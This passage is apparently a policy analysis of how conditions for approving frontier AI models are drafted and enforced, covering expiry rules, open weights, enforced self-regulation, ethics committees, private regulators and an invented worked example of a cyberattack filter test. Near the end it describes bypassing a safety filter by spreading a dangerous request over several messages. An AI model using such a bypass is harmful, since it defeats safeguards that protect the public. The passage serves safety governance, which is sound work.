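Limits on users target the people most likely to misuse the system. In the filter example, the hospitals and banks on the vetted list keep their access while anonymous users lose it. The limits mainly hurt harmless users who aren't on the list, including small firms that lack the resources for a long vetting process. Someone with a vetted customer's stolen password could still exploit the weakness.

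Automatic expiry spares the reviewer the decision to revoke, but it requires frequent retesting. If ten models each need a test every 90 days, the institute has to complete about 40 tests a year, which would keep nearly two teams busy at two weeks per test. A fair rule would extend the approval if the institute is late and end it if the developer is. A short approval may not give customers enough time to find a replacement. Customers will still depend on the product when the approval expires, so a reviewer may keep renewing a doubtful approval, as European regulators did with Translarna.

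### Frequent updates and weights that nobody can recall

Developers can change an AI system much faster than a reviewer can change a legal text. If a developer updates its filter every week, it will release 12 or 13 versions between two quarterly tests, and a condition that names one version will be out of date within a week. The invented condition covers any filter in use and requires a test before each change, but with weekly updates that would require at least 52 tests a year.

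The same problem has affected Anthropic's own rules. In October 2024 the company stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. A longer laboratory study of biological risk didn't solve the problem, because more powerful models were available by the time the study ended.

A change control plan for the filter could require a short automatic test of every update and the full test only every quarter. After a failure, a developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to restore the previous filter quickly, which disrupts customers far less than a shutdown. Few other sectors have such a mild remedy. An airline, for example, can't return a grounded aircraft to an earlier version overnight.

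None of this works after a developer publishes the weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, and the filters on DeepSeek's servers don't come with the download. A reviewer could revoke the approval, fine the developer or refuse its next model, but the copies would still work. A condition on open weights therefore has to take effect mostly before publication.

DeepSeek tests models intended for download without the protections it applies to its online service. For L2 models, it also considers releasing in stages, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. A reviewer could require several months of online use before allowing a download. Researchers and businesses would have to wait, but the developer could still withdraw the model during that time if something went wrong.

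### Results, methods and arguments

If a condition requires a method, such as running a named filter, an inspector can prove a breach by checking whether the filter is running. A breach is harder to prove if the condition requires a result, such as a blocking rate, because someone has to design a test, run it and defend it if the developer appeals. But attackers may learn to get around a named filter, and a developer that keeps running it will still comply. A required result still applies if the developer changes filters.

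Conditions that require a particular result also need a way to measure it, and many AI risks have none. METR found that xAI and Magic, unlike most other companies, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks. Microsoft's policy uses qualitative thresholds because methods for assessing these risks are still developing.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls required at each level of risk. For future models, the company now considers such lists "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what the developer must argue convincingly. This allows for safeguards that nobody has invented yet, but it makes a breach very hard to prove, because people can disagree about whether an argument is strong. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make that judgement, but the company writes that the best system would probably have third parties decide which arguments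 are adequate.

For the filter, a required result is the best choice because a test exists. A required method is better when the action itself matters, such as keeping records or testing a model without its filters. For a danger nobody can measure, the condition may have to rely on an argument, and it should then name someone outside the company to judge it.

### Whether authorship affects compliance

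A developer that writes its own condition will probably choose something it knows how to do, which should make compliance easier. People may also feel more committed to rules they have chosen. In a laboratory game described by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman in 2010, a rule that encouraged cooperation had more effect when participants had voted for it than when a computer imposed it. The comparison with a company writing rules for itself is loose, because the participants were individuals choosing a rule for a whole group.

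Anthropic's record is more direct evidence, although it covers one company that assessed itself. In October 2024 Anthropic reported several lapses in its first year under the policy. It finished one round of tests three days past its three-month deadline. Some tests didn't use basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work.

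In May 2025, the same month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic expanded the list of insiders that its ASL-3 security standard didn't have to protect against. Anthropic called the amendment minor, and the original standard may have been unrealistic, but the timing suggests that the company was fitting the requirement to what it could achieve. A reviewer with power over the text could have asked for evidence before the standard was changed.

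The policy also seems to have changed Anthropic's behaviour. The company says it led staff to develop better filters against requests related to chemical and biological weapons. Nobody can tell whether Anthropic would have built them anyway, but it at least treated its own rule as a reason to do costly work.

Compliance rates alone would be a poor way to compare drafters, because a lenient condition is easier to meet. Suppose a developer requires itself to block 90 per cent of dangerous requests, and its filter blocks 92 per cent. The developer complies, but 80 of every 1,000 dangerous requests get through. If a reviewer instead requires 98 per cent and the filter blocks 97 per cent, the developer is in breach, but only 30 of every 1,000 get through.

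## Can developer and reviewer share the drafting?

A developer may set its own requirement too low, and a reviewer may set one that the developer can't meet. They can reduce both risks by sharing the drafting. One side might write the required result and the other the method, or they might take turns revising a single text. Regulators of mines and medical research have worked in these ways for decades, though researchers have seldom measured whether shared drafting improves safety.

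### Enforced self-regulation

The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed an early form of shared drafting in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). Government would compel each company to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency would invite comments from citizens' groups, then approve the rules or send them back if they were too lenient. Breaking an approved rule would be an offence. The company would also pay for an internal compliance group, and if managers overruled that group, its director would have to tell the agency or face prosecution.

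Braithwaite argues mainly that rules written for every company tend to become vague or enormous. Laws on company accounts, for instance, often required only a "true and fair" picture, and a company in court could easily find an accountant to defend its figures. Rules for a single company can be short and precise, so a breach is easier to prove. They can also change faster, because an agency that lets one company try a new method doesn't set a precedent for the rest. He expected companies to cover hazards that officials would miss, and to feel more committed to rules they had written themselves.

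American coal mines worked partly this way. Operators wrote plans for supporting the roof, and a federal agency approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to 60 days in prison for not following the company's approved plan. Most plans took about two days of staff time to approve, but an innovative one could take 30. A plan for a frontier AI model would probably take even longer.

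Braithwaite listed nine possible weaknesses of his own proposal:

| Weakness | His reply |
|---|---|
| The agency would have to approve far more rules | Rules for one company are easier to judge, and many companies would copy standard ones |
| Companies could gain too much influence over the agency | Some limits, such as coal dust in mines, should be national and not negotiable |
| Approval would bring delay and paperwork | Companies would follow one rulebook instead of two |
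| Courts might not enforce privately written rules | They already enforced some |
| Different rules for different companies could weaken respect for the law | Agencies would insist on common minimums, and more offenders would be convicted |
| Companies would gain power over their employees | They already had that power, and government could now veto their rules |
| Companies would write loopholes | He had no satisfactory answer, but suspected that complex general rules were no better |
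| Managers can't command obedience as well as government can | Approved rules would have the force of law |
| No compliance group can be fully independent | Hiding an uncorrected violation would be a crime |

The first weakness matters less for frontier AI because an agency would deal with only a few companies. Loopholes are a greater concern because the reviewer often knows much less than the developer about how the system works.

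In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) group enforced self-regulation with other schemes in which companies manage their own risks. They argue that such schemes leave AI companies to decide both technical details and questions of values that belong to elected governments. Under an international standard on AI management, for example, each company chooses its own objectives for matters such as fairness and documents its progress. Their criticism applies less strongly to Braithwaite's version, because the agency can reject a company's rules. But the agency needs some standard to judge them by, and for many AI risks none exists.

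### Research ethics committees

Before researchers experiment on human volunteers, they usually need approval from an ethics committee. The researchers write the study plan, and the committee can approve it, refuse it or ask for changes.

Requests for changes are common, but the rate varies widely. British committees asked for changes to about 90 per cent of applications, with six or seven requests each, according to *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?*. *The role of institutional ethics committees in Austria* reports that one committee approved only about 2 per cent outright at its first evaluation. *Characterization of Factors Predicting a Favorable Opinion of Research Applications* found that a Spanish committee approved 45 per cent at the first review, and *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* reports 55 per cent. The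 proposals probably didn't differ that much in quality. Some committees ask for small corrections that others would let pass.

The Spanish committee rejected 7 per cent of applications and the Kyrgyz one rejected none. Researchers may write more careful plans because they expect a review, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove that a committee is weak.

Some of the requested changes are trivial. One British committee wanted a patient leaflet in "a less Americanised format". Others are substantive. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* reports that a Thai committee commented on the sample size of about half the clinical studies it reviewed. A trial with too few patients can expose them to risk without answering its question. In Sweden, animal ethics committees approved 18 per cent of applications only after changes, most of which were meant to reduce the animals' suffering. *Critical Analysis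 of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, which cites the Swedish figures, found "surprisingly few" studies of what such committees achieve. The number of requested changes doesn't show whether the volunteers or animals were better off.

Revision also takes time. In France in 1994, the median time to approval was 16 days for plans that needed no changes, 27 for those that needed minor changes and 48 for those that needed major ones, according to *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees*. A similar delay of about a month would matter to an AI developer that releases a new model every few months.

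### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

American ethics committees are not supposed to consider a study's long-range effects on society, so a lot of AI research falls outside their review. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to fill this gap at Stanford University. An AI institute there withheld grants until applicants had completed an Ethics and Society Review. Each applicant described the project's risks to society, the principles for reducing them, and how the research design would apply those principles. At least two academics from different fields read each statement, and the panel could ask for a revision. The institute kept the final decision on funding.

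In early statements, researchers often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a section on what the researchers would do about each risk. A reviewer can influence a draft in this way, by choosing the questions that the researchers must answer.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised risks that the researchers had missed, but they suggested remedies in only six. This suggests that outsiders can catch omissions without drafting the solution, though the panel members may have preferred to leave the remedies to the researchers.

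The researchers' promises varied in quality. The panel asked one team whether its AI tutors would replace teachers, and the team promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present. Another team, working on sensors that detect stress in office workers, at first promised only to take privacy seriously, but eventually promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper. These explanations could influence other engineers, but they wouldn't stop an employer from using the sensors to watch staff.

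Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. Of these, 58 per cent said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to take part again, though some only if they had to. In follow-up interviews covering 15 projects, only four people could name a concrete change, while six expected the review to influence their work later. One engineer described spending two hours listing ways the team's technology could be misused, because they wanted to avoid embarrassment in front of the panel.

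This evidence is encouraging but weak. The organisers evaluated their own programme, although they brought in outside interviewers, and they didn't measure researchers' views beforehand. A few participants had applied because of the review. The survey also couldn't show whether researchers kept their promises. The organisers planned to check this through annual grant reports.

The review came early enough to change most projects, but one researcher had already collected the data that the panel questioned. Computing conferences have this problem more often. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) describes how conferences may accept a paper conditionally after an ethics review, when most of the work is finished. Similarly, a reviewer who first sees an AI model after training can still ask for a filter, but it is very late to ask for different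 training data.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark would add a third drafter, a licensed private regulator. Government would set the required outcome, and the regulator would write the detailed requirements and check compliance. Every developer would have to hire a regulator but could choose which one and switch later. Clark works at Anthropic, a developer that would have to hire one.

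They illustrate the scheme with the risk that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. A government panel of experts would license firms that attack models to find weaknesses. To get a licence, a firm would have to show that its methods justify "high confidence" that a model resists the best attacks known. The panel would make this standard more precise as it gained experience.

The main argument for the scheme is that private companies spend billions making AI more powerful but very little on tools for governing it. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can build those tools, and expect competition between private regulators to attract the necessary money and engineers. A regulator with licences from several countries could also spare developers some duplicate reviews. The bills in Congress that use private verifiers are based on a similar idea. *A Framework for the Private Governance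 of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which developers that join receive legal protection, which they can lose if they break the private body's rules.

Developers may look for a lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their customers cheat, and cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. They propose that government measure the results and suspend or revoke the licences of regulators that fall short. Private regulators would then compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how much safety they deliver.

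This could work for self-driving cars, because accidents are frequent enough to count, but it would work badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developers under a strict regulator have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a lenient one have a 3 per cent chance. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 95 per cent under the strict regulator and still 86 per cent under the lenient one. Government would have to judge the regulators' tests instead of their results, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to supply.

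Hadfield and Clark also concede that two or three developers would be too few to support a competitive market, and frontier AI has only a handful. Government could assign a regulator to each developer, which would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient one but remove much of the competition. That is probably worthwhile for catastrophic risks, because competition helps little if nobody can tell which regulator is better.

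### Four ways to divide the drafting

| Procedure | Who writes what | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer drafts, reviewer may amend | Developer writes the full text; reviewer writes changes | Uses the developer's knowledge | Reviewer may not notice what is missing |
| Reviewer sets the result, developer the method | Reviewer writes the target and the test; developer designs the safeguard | The safeguard can change without a new condition | Needs a good test |
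| Standard conditions plus special ones | Reviewer writes or approves a common text; either side proposes additions | Cheap, and treats developers alike | Common text can become outdated |
| Rival drafts with published reasons | Each side writes a full text; a separate body chooses | Exposes omissions and weak arguments | Slow, and needs a third party |

Ethics committees use the first procedure. It suits risks that only the developer understands well, but the reviewer's power to amend the draft helps little if the reviewer lacks the time to use it. A list of questions that every draft must answer, like Stanford's, makes omissions easier to spot.

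China already has standard conditions for AI that generates text or images. According to Hadfield and Clark, a technical standard requires developers to compile at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and at most 5 per cent of the second. The figures resemble those in the invented filter condition, but here the developer knows the questions because it writes them.

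Standard conditions also need to be adaptable to unusual systems. Nuclear operators start from a standard text and adapt it to their plant. American mine law lets an operator ask to replace a safety standard with its own method if the method protects miners at least as well. Braithwaite reports that officials granted about 600 such requests in roughly the law's first five years, and that each took about three days of staff time. An AI developer could likewise propose a substitute for a standard condition, but would have to show that it is equally safe.

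If the developer and reviewer write rival drafts, neither should see the other's before finishing its own, so that the first figure doesn't influence the second. If the deciding body must choose one draft unchanged, both sides also have a reason to be moderate. Suppose the body thinks a blocking rate of 97 per cent is right, the developer proposes 90 and the reviewer proposes 99. The body will choose 99, but it would have chosen the developer's draft if the developer had proposed 96. The reviewer can't be the deciding body, because it wrote one of the drafts. This procedure is too slow for routine updates, but it could settle a few disputed terms or the wording of a standard condition.

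### The filter condition, step by step

The second procedure fits the invented filter condition well, because a test exists. With further invented details, it could work like this:

1. The developer's safety case admits that the model could help with cyberattacks if nothing filtered its answers, and lists the ways people might misuse it.
2. The regulator writes the required result, with the same figures as before: the filter may miss 40 of the 2,000 hidden dangerous requests and block 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones. The developer has two weeks to object.
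3. The developer designs the filter and writes a plan for what to do if it breaks down. The regulator may point out gaps but doesn't approve the design.
4. The testing institute runs the test. The filter misses 52 dangerous requests, 12 more than the limit, and wrongly blocks 80 harmless ones, which is within the limit of 100.

The developer asks to see the 52 misses and objects that 15 of them are ordinary textbook questions. If the developer is right, the filter missed 37 of 1,985 dangerous requests, or 1.9 per cent, and should pass. The institute compiled the test set, so it shouldn't settle this dispute. Three experts who work for neither side get ten days to read the 15 requests. They also read a sample of the requests that the filter blocked, because correcting only the misses could never hurt the developer.

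The experts find no errors in the sample but agree that nine of the 15 requests are harmless. That leaves 43 misses in 1,991, or 2.2 per cent, so the filter still fails. The model stays unreleased during the dispute, which gives the developer a reason to settle it quickly. The developer retrains the filter, which then passes the test on a fresh set, with 31 misses and 90 wrongful blocks. The regulator hasn't had to change the condition.

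Two months after release, a researcher finds that people can get past the filter by spreading a dangerous request over several messages. The original condition requires a test before any change goes live, which would delay the repair. A clause for urgent repairs could let the developer tighten, but not loosen, the filter immediately, provided it tells the institute within 24 hours and the institute tests the new version within a week. The clause could also raise the cap on wrongful blocks to 3 per cent for 14 days, since a hasty repair will probably block too much.

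The regulator also needs the power to order urgent repairs. The hidden test set has no requests spread over several messages, so a developer that did nothing about them could still pass. The regulator could order a repair within three days, but it should first give the developer a few hours to comment on the draft, to avoid another impossible demand like the one in the Fable 5 order. The repair order could lapse after 30 days unless the regulator publishes its reasons and adds the new kind of request to the test set.

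### Who should check a text that both sides wrote

The checker should be someone who wrote none of the text. In the filter example, the institute wrote the test set, so the outside experts could audit it once a year.

The problem is worse if the developer and regulator write the whole condition together, because neither will want to report that it failed. Stanford's review had a mild version of this, since its chairs advised researchers on how to respond to the panel and then helped judge the responses. For a jointly written AI condition, the regulator could assign a tester that took no part in the drafting and can publish its results without either side's consent.

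The developer's own compliance staff are still useful for daily checks. At one Australian drug factory that Braithwaite visited, three company inspectors arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance.

But internal inspectors may write less frankly if a regulator reads all their reports. For this reason, the FDA decided not to ask routinely for the findings of the internal units that check drug-testing laboratories. Braithwaite suggested keeping such reports confidential as long as managers act on them. Under such a rule, if an AI developer's compliance staff found that the filter was missing 60 requests in 2,000 and managers refused to restrict access, the head of compliance would have to tell the regulator.
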